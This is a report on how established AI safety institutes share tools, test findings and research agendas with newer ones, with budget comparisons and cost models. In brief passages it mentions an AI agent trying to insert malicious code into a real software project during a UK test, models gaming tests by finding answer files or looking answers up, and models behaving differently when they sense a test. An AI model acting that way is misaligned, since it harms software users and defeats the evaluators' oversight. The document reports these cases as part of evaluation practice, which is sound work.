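# How established AI safety institutes help newer ones build capacity: shared tools, shared research and the pace of policy work

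## AI safety institutes and what they can pass to one another

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises policymakers. Official names vary, and some have changed. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one has had three names in three years. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. About a dozen other governments, counting the European Union as one, have since set up such a body or decided to. The older institutes, especially the British one, have software, trained staff and agreements with AI companies that the newer ones mostly lack. Every government starting an institute now has a practical interest in how much of this the older institutes can share,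 and whether sharing it speeds up safety research and policy.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical offices inside government that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. They do research, help to develop standards and cooperate with foreign counterparts, and all three activities involve testing. But in October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete tests. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development itself and planned to use other institutes' work through partnerships. Araujo and colleagues thought Canada and the EU might end up in a similar position.

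The main forum for such exchanges is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Ten members launched the Network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

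The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes pledged in their *Mission statement* (2024) to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development". The American hosts also hoped to "minimize duplication of resources", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

Several institutes are outside the Network. Germany and Italy had both signed the Seoul statement, but Kenya took the last founding place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany's National Security Council decided only in June 2026 to create an institute, and four cities were still competing to host it in September, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). India also has an institute outside the Network and, according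 to the think tank CEPA, so do Brazil, Israel and China.

### A small example of a test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, if a ministry wants to know whether a new language model would help criminals break into small businesses' websites, an institute might write 50 short web programs, plant one security flaw in each, and ask the model to find the flaw, exploit it and explain what it did.

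The first attempts may well fail simply because the model misreads the instructions, refuses, or reaches a set limit on how long it can reason. Testers therefore adjust prompts, tools and settings to find out how well the model can perform, which is called elicitation. They risk fitting their instructions so closely to these 50 programs that the score doesn't apply to any others.

The Network's members address this in their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests keeping two to five items for free experiment, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Here that could mean 3, 35 and 12 programs. If the model solves ten of the final twelve, its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to 95%, so someone has to write a much larger set for a serious test.

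Because the model runs code, the testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its actions cannot affect outside systems. Wählisch recounts a July 2026 case in which that isolation was incomplete. The UK institute was testing AI agents (systems that use tools and act without step-by-step instructions) with access to the live internet, and one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

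A simple program can check whether the model broke in. Judging the explanation requires reading it, and testing many models repeatedly may produce thousands of explanations. Institutes therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers or actions. The judge can also be wrong or biased, so NAAIMES advises comparing its grades with human grades on a representative sample.

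### From a policymaker's question to a usable answer

The ministry's question has to pass through six steps before it comes back as something officials can use.

1. Choose the question. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test, whereas "can it find flaws in small web programs that a beginner would miss?" will do. France's institute, in a paper that the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, recommends starting from the decision: who will take it, and which results would change what they do next.
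2. Obtain the model. If it is on sale, an account with a provider is enough, although different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If the developer has not released it, the developer has to agree.
3. Build the test. Testers look through existing public tests, discard those that measure something else or that leading models already pass with ease, and fix the procedure. They write the code and do the elicitation.
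4. Run it. NAAIMES advises small trial runs before the full one, several attempts at each item, and complete logs that include the model version and every setting. Without these nobody can repeat the test later.
5. Check it. Staff read the transcripts, because a high score can be false: models have found solution files left lying in the test environment, or looked up the answers online. A low score can be false too, if the provider served a degraded copy of the model. And a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.
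6. Report it. The ministry needs the result together with its uncertainty and limits. Canada's institute argues for openness about purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous material such as test questions on biological weapons.

An institute with everything in place can publish findings on a new model quickly. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the UK institute published its findings six days later, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The work probably took more than six days, since the institute often receives models before they are announced and had already spent years building tests.

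### Money, staff and legal powers

Few institutes are in that position. The UK AI Security Institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The institute had more than 200 people in total in September 2025, according to a comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office. Its annual budget is £66 million, or very roughly $88 million. Larger sums in the press are separate awards, not part of the annual budget. Mint's *AI oversight* lists one of £240 million in 2025 beside the annual figure, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another of £120 million, announced in October 2026.

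The American institute gets far less money than the British one, and its funding has been flat for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The higher estimate is closer to the ratio of the two annual budgets.

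Japan's institute is smaller still. The Cabinet Office lists a single supplementary allocation for it, worth about £1.9 million at the exchange rate in the same document. In December 2025 the government drafted a plan to double the staff immediately, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The prime minister has since spoken of growing to around 200 staff, JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports.

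Singapore instead gave the job to an existing research centre. CIO World Asia's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) reported the original investment in the centre, and NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported its new role. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* gives the initial funding for Canada and the EU.

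| Institute | Founded | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Source for budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £66m a year (September 2026) | More than 200 (September 2025) | None over companies | Mint; Japan's Cabinet Office |
| United States | November 2023 | $10m a year (fiscal 2026) | Less than a third of the UK's (July 2026) | None over companies | FedScoop; Transformer |
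| Japan | February 2024 | ¥380m, one supplementary budget (fiscal 2024) | About 30 (December 2025) | None; not a regulator | Japan's Cabinet Office; Asia News Network |
| Singapore | May 2024, in a centre launched in 2022 | S$50m, set-up money (2022) | – | None | CIO World Asia |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50m over five years (2024–2029) | – | None | Centre for Future Generations |
| European Union (AI Office) | 2024 | €46.5m, set-up money (2024) | – | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Centre for Future Generations |

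Only the British and American budgets are directly comparable, because the other four are set-up grants, a five-year total and a one-off allocation. Institutes outside the EU can tell the company and the government about a serious flaw, but they have no legal power to order a fix or delay a release. They can test unreleased models only if the developers choose to cooperate.

An early start also doesn't guarantee that an institute can keep helping others. FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more or less the same role. A year later the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House planned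 to take three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A newer institute that relied on the American reports would have had to find another source by then.

### What one institute can give another

Seven kinds of help can pass between institutes. They differ in what the receiver must already have, and in whose consent it needs.

- Software for building and running tests. The UK institute gives its package, Inspect, away, and Moonshot, from Singapore, does a similar job. Neither calls for special permission, but somebody has to be able to program.
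- Test sets. Many public ones come with the software. Institutes keep others private, either because models might learn the answers in training or because the questions themselves are hazardous, and then the receiver needs the owner's permission. In both cases it needs staff who know the subject well enough to tell whether the test fits the question.
- Written methods, such as the Network's guidance or the UK institute's Engineering Playbook. Anyone can read the guidance. Applying it takes judgement, and NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first.
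- Research agendas and early results. In 2024 the Network outlined a joint agenda on AI-generated images, audio and text, and governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to the work. A published agenda is free to use. Unpublished results require the consent of whoever holds them, and they are of little use to an institute without researchers in the same field.
- Test findings. A published report asks the least of its reader, though someone still has to judge whether it holds for another language or another version of the model. The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain government agencies and companies, so the rest depends on permission.
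- Staff experience, through advice, visits or secondments. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year, though the visit need not have been the cause. The lending institute has to spare the person, and the host needs people of its own who will stay and use what they learn.
- Access to models or computers. This needs both skilled staff and permission, and for an unreleased model the permission is usually not the institute's to give. Anthropic gave Mythos to only one government body outside the United States, the British one. Agreements between pairs of institutes can provide for shared research and testing, but they do not remove the developer's say. Public computers are simpler to lend, if the government that pays for them agrees and the borrower has engineers to run the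 tests.

These kinds of help apply to different steps. A research agenda helps an institute choose the question, software and test sets help it build and run the test, and written methods help it build and check the test. Access to a model removes the obstacle at the second step but doesn't help with the other five. A finding from another institute can save the most time, because it may replace every step between the question and the report. This works only if the other institute asked the same question about the same model and is willing to share the answer.

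## The case for sharing tools and research plans early

Most of this help is more useful the earlier it arrives. An AI safety institute (AISI) that has already written its own testing software gains little from somebody else's, and one that has hired people for one line of research can't easily move them to a better one. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that secondments and shared tools could narrow the gaps in technical skill between countries. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr (2025) argued in five steps that the established institutes would benefit too.

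1. Even the British and American institutes have limited capacity, so it suits them if others do some of the work.
2. They hold information that newer institutes lack. Some comes from AI companies, and some they produce themselves, such as methods and standards.
3. If they pass on preliminary results, research agendas, evaluation methods and perhaps software early, newer institutes don't have to work out the same things again.
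4. The newer institutes then reach the research frontier sooner, meaning the current best methods, early results and open questions in a field.
5. From there they contribute to goals that all the institutes share, and the established ones reach those goals faster than they would alone.

Thurnherr argues this without measurements, and the later steps of the argument are weaker than the earlier ones. Shared software almost certainly saves some work, because newer institutes don't need to rewrite programs they can download. But they also need researchers to reach the frontier, and once there they may prefer problems that the older institutes don't care about. For example, a government that set up its institute to test chatbots in its own language may not want to study AI-assisted hacking.

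A few signs suggest that newer institutes are contributing. In March 2025 the EU's AI Office had not run any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, *Looking Ahead*, 2025). The UK institute had evaluated 16 models by then. In July the AI Office was one of three Network members running the cybersecurity tests in the third joint testing exercise, a test that several institutes design, run or analyse together (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). That month Canada's institute signed a C$1 million partnership with the UK institute to fund research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend (Government of Canada, *Question Period Note*).

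Neither case shows that sharing was the reason. The AI Office had its own money and was recruiting, and an institute can help to pay for research without having used another's software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that safety non-profits around the world have adopted the UK institute's tools and that Britain often helped other countries to set up institutes. That is good evidence that the help reached people, but weaker evidence of what they went on to discover.

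### What the sharer gets back

Thurnherr expects institutes that share early to gain trust and closer agreement on standards, as well as more capable partners. The British and American institutes know more than the others, so other governments may hold them more responsible for preventing harm. Sharing openly would show that they take this responsibility seriously and make later cooperation easier. With closer agreement on standards, AI companies would have fewer conflicting expectations to meet across countries and less reason to move to wherever standards are weakest.

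An institute can't build capacity, trust and agreement by sharing just one thing. Thurnherr expects shared software to build capacity but is unsure whether it would increase trust or agreement. Shared evaluation standards should help more with agreement, and lessons on how to build up an institute should help more with trust. Thurnherr would hold back other material, such as results on unreleased models.

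An established institute may also have less to share later. Thurnherr warns that the British and American institutes could lose their advantage in information, and Britain's came into doubt in September 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. In October the British AI minister confirmed that the British institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If it had lost access, other countries could still have used the software and methods it had already shared.

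### An illustrative cost model

It is easy to calculate what a shared tool saves if one is free to make up the numbers, and the numbers here are made up. Suppose that *n* institutes need the same tool. Each would spend *F* person-months building its own (a person-month is one person's work for a month) or *a* person-months adopting a shared one. The sharer spends *s* person-months on support. It has already built the tool for its own use, so that cost doesn't count. The saving is

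*n*(*F* − *a*) − *s*.

If five institutes would each need 24 person-months to build a tool but 6 to adopt a shared one, and support takes 12 person-months in total, sharing saves 5 × (24 − 6) − 12 = 78 person-months. Small changes in these assumptions can eliminate this saving.

| Case | Total without sharing | Total with sharing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 120 | 42 | 78 |
| Support costs 90 instead of 12 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
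| Adoption costs 22 each instead of 6 | 120 | 122 | −2 |
| Only two of the five would have built their own | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Only one of the five would have built its own | 24 | 42 | −18 |

The saving disappears once support takes *n*(*F* − *a*) person-months, or once adoption takes each institute *F* − *s*/*n*, which is 21.6 person-months here. Adoption could take that much work if the tool fits badly, for example if an institute must rewrite most of the code to run its tests on a closed government network.

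The formula also overstates the savings from sharing because it assumes that every institute would otherwise have built the tool, and some would have gone without it. If only one of the five would have built its own, sharing raises total spending by 18 person-months and gives four institutes a tool they would have lacked, which may well be worth the extra spending.

Delay also reduces the saving. If each institute has already spent *e* person-months on its own version when the shared one appears, the saving falls to *n*(*F* − *e* − *a*) − *s*. With the original figures, the saving reaches zero when each institute has spent 15.6 of its 24 person-months.

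Sharing leaves each adopter 18 person-months better off but the sharer 12 worse off. To recover those 12 person-months, the sharer needs each of the five adopters to do 2.4 person-months of work that the sharer would otherwise have done, a little over an eighth of what each adopter saved. The sharer therefore benefits directly only if Thurnherr is right that the newer institutes will contribute to common goals.

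A similar calculation applies to sharing evaluation results. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, say that organisations waste computing power by independently reproducing the same results, and they propose a common database of trusted ones. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has since introduced a shared format that records each score with the context needed to interpret it, and a public dataset in that format. Some repetition is still useful as a check, and the model doesn't account for that benefit.

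### Who does the supporting

The first objection to early sharing is that it takes up the established institute's scarce staff time. Thurnherr concedes that it takes time and money to find the right information, decide what can be shared and send it. Partners may also come to expect material that staff would still have to write. The UK institute has accepted some of this burden. When it became the Network's coordinator, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, said it would focus on "supporting partners", according to the UK government.

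Abbas and colleagues describe the work involved in maintaining Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests that run on the UK institute's Inspect software, after doing it for eight months. Maintainers choose worthwhile tests from a constant stream of new ones. Contributors rewrite them for Inspect, then run leading models on part of each test to check whether the scores come within 5% of the original. Fairly often the scores don't match because the original researchers didn't report some of their settings, and someone has to find the cause. To limit costs, contributors often run only 10–20% of a test or stop at $100, which can hide rare errors. Whenever someone updates a test, people have to repeat the manual checks.

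Much of this work was done outside the UK institute, though. The institute paid for development and maintenance, and staff of Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, ran the collection. Volunteer engineers rewrote tests in groups of five to ten under one manager, for five weeks at a time, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the coordination. An institute that has money but few spare engineers can therefore pay for much of the support its tools need.

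The burden of sharing also depends on the size of the institute doing it. The 12 person-months in the model are about 0.5% of a year's work for an institute with 200 people, and over 3% for one with 30. These averages understate the strain if the same two engineers answer all the questions.

Staff are harder to share than tools. In their first partnership, in May 2024, Britain and Canada promised measures to ease secondments and to share computing resources, including some of the UK institute's priority access to public computers, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. When they renewed the partnership almost two and a half years later, in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still listed staff exchanges as something to explore. If two close allies with functioning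 institutes find it this slow, newer institutes shouldn't count on borrowing staff soon.

### How the Network shared its open questions

Sharing a list of research questions takes far fewer resources than sharing software or staff, and the Network has recently tried it. In December 2025 the American institute hosted the Network's members, along with companies and technical organisations, in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. In February 2026 the Network published what they had and had not agreed on.

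The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement that few evaluators would dispute. Several apply to any careful test, such as deciding on the question before testing and reporting uncertainty. The members also agreed that evaluators should match test settings to the purpose, describe each evaluation separately, state the main findings in plain language and consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

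The five open questions were harder, and newer institutes took up most of them. Singapore's and Canada's answers came out on 8 July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute summarised both, along with France's, later that month. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* refers to a post by the EU AI Office.

| Open question, February 2026 | Response by July 2026 |
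|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm? | The EU AI Office's post on the risks that a test addresses appears to take this up |
| What should evaluators prioritise? | Paper by France's institute |
| What information should they share? | Paper by Canada's institute |
| How flexible should report templates be? | A brief remark in Canada's paper: useful, but they must stay flexible |
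| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | Paper by Singapore's institute |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is a typical example of such an answer. A system is the complete product around a model, including its documents, filters and tools. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. The paper therefore advises testers to use the system as its customers would and to reproduce its tools and memory in a sandbox. It also advises them to decide in advance which failures are unacceptable regardless of the overall score. It ends with new open questions, including how to compare results between systems that do different jobs.

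The Network published the list about ten weeks after the San Diego talks, and the first answers followed less than five months later. That is fairly quick for ten governments. The answers came from members other than Britain and the United States, much as one would expect from Thurnherr's argument.

It is harder to show that sharing the questions produced answers sooner. Singapore's paper adapts a testing guide from another Singaporean public body and draws on a joint test with South Korea, so the institute might have written much of it anyway. All three papers give advice, and their publication dates don't show whether other institutes now test better. The Network also shared less than Thurnherr proposes. A list of questions is useful, but a newer institute would learn more from the unfinished methods and preliminary results of people already working on those questions.

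The Network's written advice also lags behind its members' practice. NAAIMES limited its July guidance to existing automated tests, leaving out how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. For most problems specific to testing agents, the guidance refers readers to other documents, although Network members had tested agents together a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute expects agents to be a focus of the next round.

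### Plans that are hard to change

Thurnherr also mentions the risk that an early agenda commits everyone to a mistaken plan. Once several institutes have adopted a strategy, they may have hired people, awarded grants and bought computers to suit it. An institute can drop a bad idea more easily when it works alone than when it has to persuade its partners to drop it too.

The Network's work on automated tests shows how this could happen. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the agreement reached in San Diego reflects many of the American institute's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. It also says that the institute takes part in the Network partly to see "American values" reflected. The Network's July guidance then built on the same draft. The American institute thus gained the closer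 agreement on standards that Thurnherr promises to institutes that share. The other members benefit only if the draft is right, and NAAIMES itself warns that automated grading can draw evaluators towards what a machine can score easily and away from what they wanted to know. The Canadian AI Safety Institute adds that overly rigid alignment between evaluators could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

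The risk depends on what the institutes share. Software is fairly easy to abandon because an institute can keep its questions and run them on something else. A joint research plan with budgets attached is much harder to give up. A list of open questions commits nobody to an answer, and NIST called even the agreed points a "preliminary consensus". If an institute circulates a draft plan, its partners may also find any mistakes before anyone has spent much on it. This only works if the newer institutes have enough expertise to tell an older one that it is wrong.

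## The case for dividing the work among institutes

Even with shared software, a small institute has too few people to test for everything. Australia's government announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding. The institute's first job advertisements covered chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, disinformation and wider risks to society. The personal blog hey.paris calls this a broad remit for the money and argues that "Australia needs a niche".

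A small institute that copies a large one will probably get the same answers later and less reliably. It may be more useful if it specialises in a subject, group of languages or use of AI where it has an advantage, and relies on others for the rest. The advantage needn't be technical. Singapore's institute tests whether models' safety filters work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. An institute in London could do the same, but it would first have to find people who speak those languages.

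Language failures can be serious. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) cites an international scientific panel's finding that AI systems had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon wouldn't detect that error.

### Two institutes and two tests

Suppose a large and a small institute both want to know whether a new model helps with hacking and whether its safety filters work in the main language of the small institute's country. The large institute cares about the second question because people elsewhere could use that language to get around the filters. The figures below are invented and are in person-months.

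| | Large institute | Small institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | 10 | 24 | – |
| Language test | 8 | 6 | – |
| Each does both tests | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Each does one test and spends 2 checking the other's result | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Saving | 6 | 22 | 28 |

If the small institute has four people for this work, it gets both answers in two months instead of seven and a half. The large institute saves some work but hardly any time, because it has more staff and must wait for the language result.

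Dividing the work can make sense even if the large institute is faster at both tests. Suppose it could do the language test in 5 person-months. If it did both tests itself and shared the results, the total would fall slightly, from 20 person-months to 19. But its own staff would spend 15 person-months instead of 12, and everyone else is usually waiting for them. Under the principle economists call comparative advantage, the small institute should do the work at which it is least behind.

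### Specialising by subject

*Safer together*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies this idea to the Network. It draws on a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, and suggests that some institutes could focus on responding to AI incidents and others on technical tests. If they shared what they learned, they would compete less for the same few experts. The post also proposes mutual recognition, under which the whole Network would recognise a test run by one member, so AI developers would face fewer repeated tests.

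CSIS also thought that dividing the work would bring savings, but that 2024 was too early to assign roles because most institutes were only months old. It suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes do more of the general work for the time being, while members such as Kenya and Australia contribute in more specialised ways. By late 2026 the oldest institutes had been running for three years, so the objection about timing is weaker.

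The institutes have already divided some of the work without anyone assigning roles. In 2026, France, Canada and Singapore each wrote a paper on a different one of the Network's open questions. In May, the UK AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings. The agreement makes it easier for Australia to leave some subjects to Britain, though it doesn't specify which.

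### Membership tiers and working groups

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes a more formal plan, which would divide participants into three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help to run the Network |
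| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources, observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Join particular groups or projects, use some resources | Give expert advice and support public engagement |

The Network would divide the work mainly through working groups. Standing groups would handle continuing tasks such as monitoring AI incidents, and project groups would produce one thing, such as a particular test, and then close. Members would ideally join the groups where they have the most to offer. Adan and colleagues worry that if every member works on everything, the Network will settle for whatever its least interested or least able members can manage. A common fund could pay for members that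 can't afford to take part. Contributions would be voluntary at first and might later follow a formula based on, for example, the size of each economy.

Adan and colleagues don't expect even core members to share everything with each other. Companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if the results go to the whole Network, and governments may hold back results that bear on national security. They therefore advise against trying to get unreleased models for the Network as a whole. This limits the plan, because the large institute in the example might be unable to share the hacking result.

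### One institute for a whole region

Dividing work among national institutes still requires every country to have an institute. Adan and colleagues say this might be wasteful. *Safer together* points to the EU's seat in the Network as a model for groups of countries that want to take part without institutes of their own.

Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, proposes such a body for Africa. The continent has 54 countries with very different resources, and Orembo thinks it unlikely that each could build a sophisticated testing institute. One institute working through the African Union could pool the few available experts and build on the Union's existing agreements, including its Data Policy Framework and Continental AI Strategy. Orembo would also give civil society groups a central part, because they often see harm in communities long before it appears in an official report. The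 proposal leaves room for national work such as Kenya's. It has no budget or founding date yet.

The EU is a weaker precedent than it appears. France has its own seat beside the EU's, and Germany has since decided to create an institute too, so the regional body has added to the number of institutes in Europe as much as it has limited it. The regional body also started slowly. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit more than three months after its launch, whereas the British institute had published a progress report and recruited prominent researchers within 81 days. The delay may have had little to do with the office being regional, since it also had a large new law to enforce.

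ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted a declaration on 26 October 2025 to establish an AI safety network (ASEAN, 2025). The network's functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

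The network has been slow to open, however. In July, ASEAN's secretary-general still said it would be formally established later in the year (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). Governments in the region want some of what it would offer. In September, a Vietnamese deputy minister proposed that ASEAN and China share risk assessment methods and account for local languages and cultures in testing (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN*, 2026). In November, Japan's prime minister announced a separate AI safety partnership with ASEAN (Daily Tribune, *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*, 2026). The declaration, host city and new partnership don't yet show that the region can pool its testing.

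### When can one institute rely on another's result?

If the large institute sends the small one its hacking result, the small one first needs to know that both measure the same thing. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. If one institute reports the first figure and the other reports the second, the same model will look far more dangerous in one country than in the other. CSIS therefore wanted the Network to agree on common methods before it tried more ambitious projects. It gave the example of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because institutes may understand the term differently.

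The result also has to come with its logs and a note of any known faults in the test. The large institute may want to keep part of this secret. Adan and colleagues suggest secure channels for such material, which they compare to the ones national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. Without something like these channels, the small institute might get a conclusion it can't judge.

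The small institute also has to trust that its partner is competent and would report bad news about a company in the partner's own country. Mutual recognition makes this trust more important, because every member would then accept one institute's mistake, at least until somebody ran a second test.

Finally, the result must be relevant to the country that receives it, which depends heavily on the subject. A flaw in widely used web software works much the same way everywhere, so a hacking result should apply fairly well in other countries. But an institute can learn almost nothing about translation into Yoruba from a test of medical translation into Malay. Orembo argues more broadly that a model can pass every test of dangerous capabilities and still do harm where, for example, people can't appeal against an automated welfare decision. A small institute can therefore rely on others more safely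 to find out what a model can do than to find out what happens when its own government uses the model.

### Keeping enough skill to judge

In the example, checking takes two person-months if the small institute employs somebody who understands hacking tests. An institute that has hired only linguists can read the report but can't tell whether the testers missed something, and it may not know which questions to ask.

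The proponents partly accept this. *Safer together* says it is useful for every institute to contribute broadly as well as specialise, and Adan and colleagues would let some participants join working groups in order to learn. The Straits Times reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, wants every nation to have a minimum of safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI. A specialist institute has the staff time for something like this, because in the example it saves 22 person-months on a single pair of tests, enough to employ nearly two generalists for a year. But a finance ministry may see the same saving as a reason to cut the institute's budget.

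### Who stays junior?

Tiers could also keep newer institutes in a minor role. Under Adan and colleagues' plan, associates would have no vote. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would have permanent places in the secretariat, and one to three other core members would rotate through it. CSIS would likewise give more influence to members that contribute more money, time and expertise. An institute with few resources would then have little say over what the Network studies, including whether it studies the problems Orembo describes.

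Both proposals address this by letting roles change. CSIS expects members to take on more as they mature, and Adan and colleagues would rotate more of the secretariat's places as more countries develop strong institutes. Joint funding would help poorer members make significant contributions. These are reasonable answers, but they depend on the older members agreeing to give up some control later, and "established" is a vague standard for deciding when a member should take on a larger role.

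The tiers also conflict with specialisation. Only core members could lead working groups, so an associate that knew the most about testing in its own languages could join that group but not run it. It would be better to let the most expert member lead each group, whatever its tier. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the Network's papers on their chosen questions without having a higher rank than other members.

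### When a partner withdraws

*Safer together* itself warns that relying too much on partners in critical areas could be very damaging, because a political shift or a diplomatic quarrel can end the cooperation. Such changes can come quickly. When the American government renamed its institute in June 2025, it also gave the institute the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, according to hey.paris. A foreign institute that planned to use American findings to support new rules could no longer assume that the two institutes had the same aims.

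In the example, the small institute would have to do both tests after a withdrawal. This would take 30 person-months, the same as if it had never divided the work, but only if it still had hacking specialists, and by then it may have none. If rebuilding that skill increased the work for the hacking test from 24 to 40 person-months, the total would be 46, and four people would need almost a year. Dividing the work would still save effort on average as long as the chance of withdrawal was below about 58%, but that wouldn't be much help to a government that needed the answer during an emergency.

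An obvious precaution is to have at least two institutes working on each critical subject, but this is hard to arrange at present. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British institute as the only well-resourced one, so there may be no second institute able to run the most demanding tests.

The blog hey.paris recommends establishing Australia's institute by law, so that a new government can't easily change its purpose. This would make Australia a more dependable partner but wouldn't protect it from changes in other countries. A small institute can protect itself better by asking for the test code and documentation along with each result, since it can keep using them if the partner leaves.

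## The case for each country running its own tests

Shared test code only helps an institute that can run it. Staff may spend years translating questions and grading answers for other institutes' tests without learning to run the tests themselves. People who want each country to run its own tests therefore argue that an institute can join every joint exercise and receive every tool, and still be unable to evaluate a model independently. Eswatini launched a standards centre in October 2026 partly to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

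Outsiders may also not think to test for a country's own problems. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias gives the example of BBQ, an established test of bias. It covers nine characteristics, including age, race and religion, but not caste, so it misses a common kind of discrimination in India. Before their first experiment, the Indian evaluators who adapted BBQ had to check the questions, hire people to judge whether they suited India, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures. An institute abroad would have had little reason to go to this trouble. Orembo reports that Costa Rica's science minister made the broader point, at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, that if a few countries hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks.

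### Who controls the test, and who controls the computers

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues make the most detailed version of this argument in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Adan also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for membership tiers. They count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Their framework has four parts, each with its own question.

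- Power. Who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources that the test needs?
- Access. On what terms can the evaluators use those resources, and for how long? Do they run models themselves or work on answers that somebody else collected?
- Adequacy. Is the evaluation rigorous enough, and does it suit the place where people will use the results?
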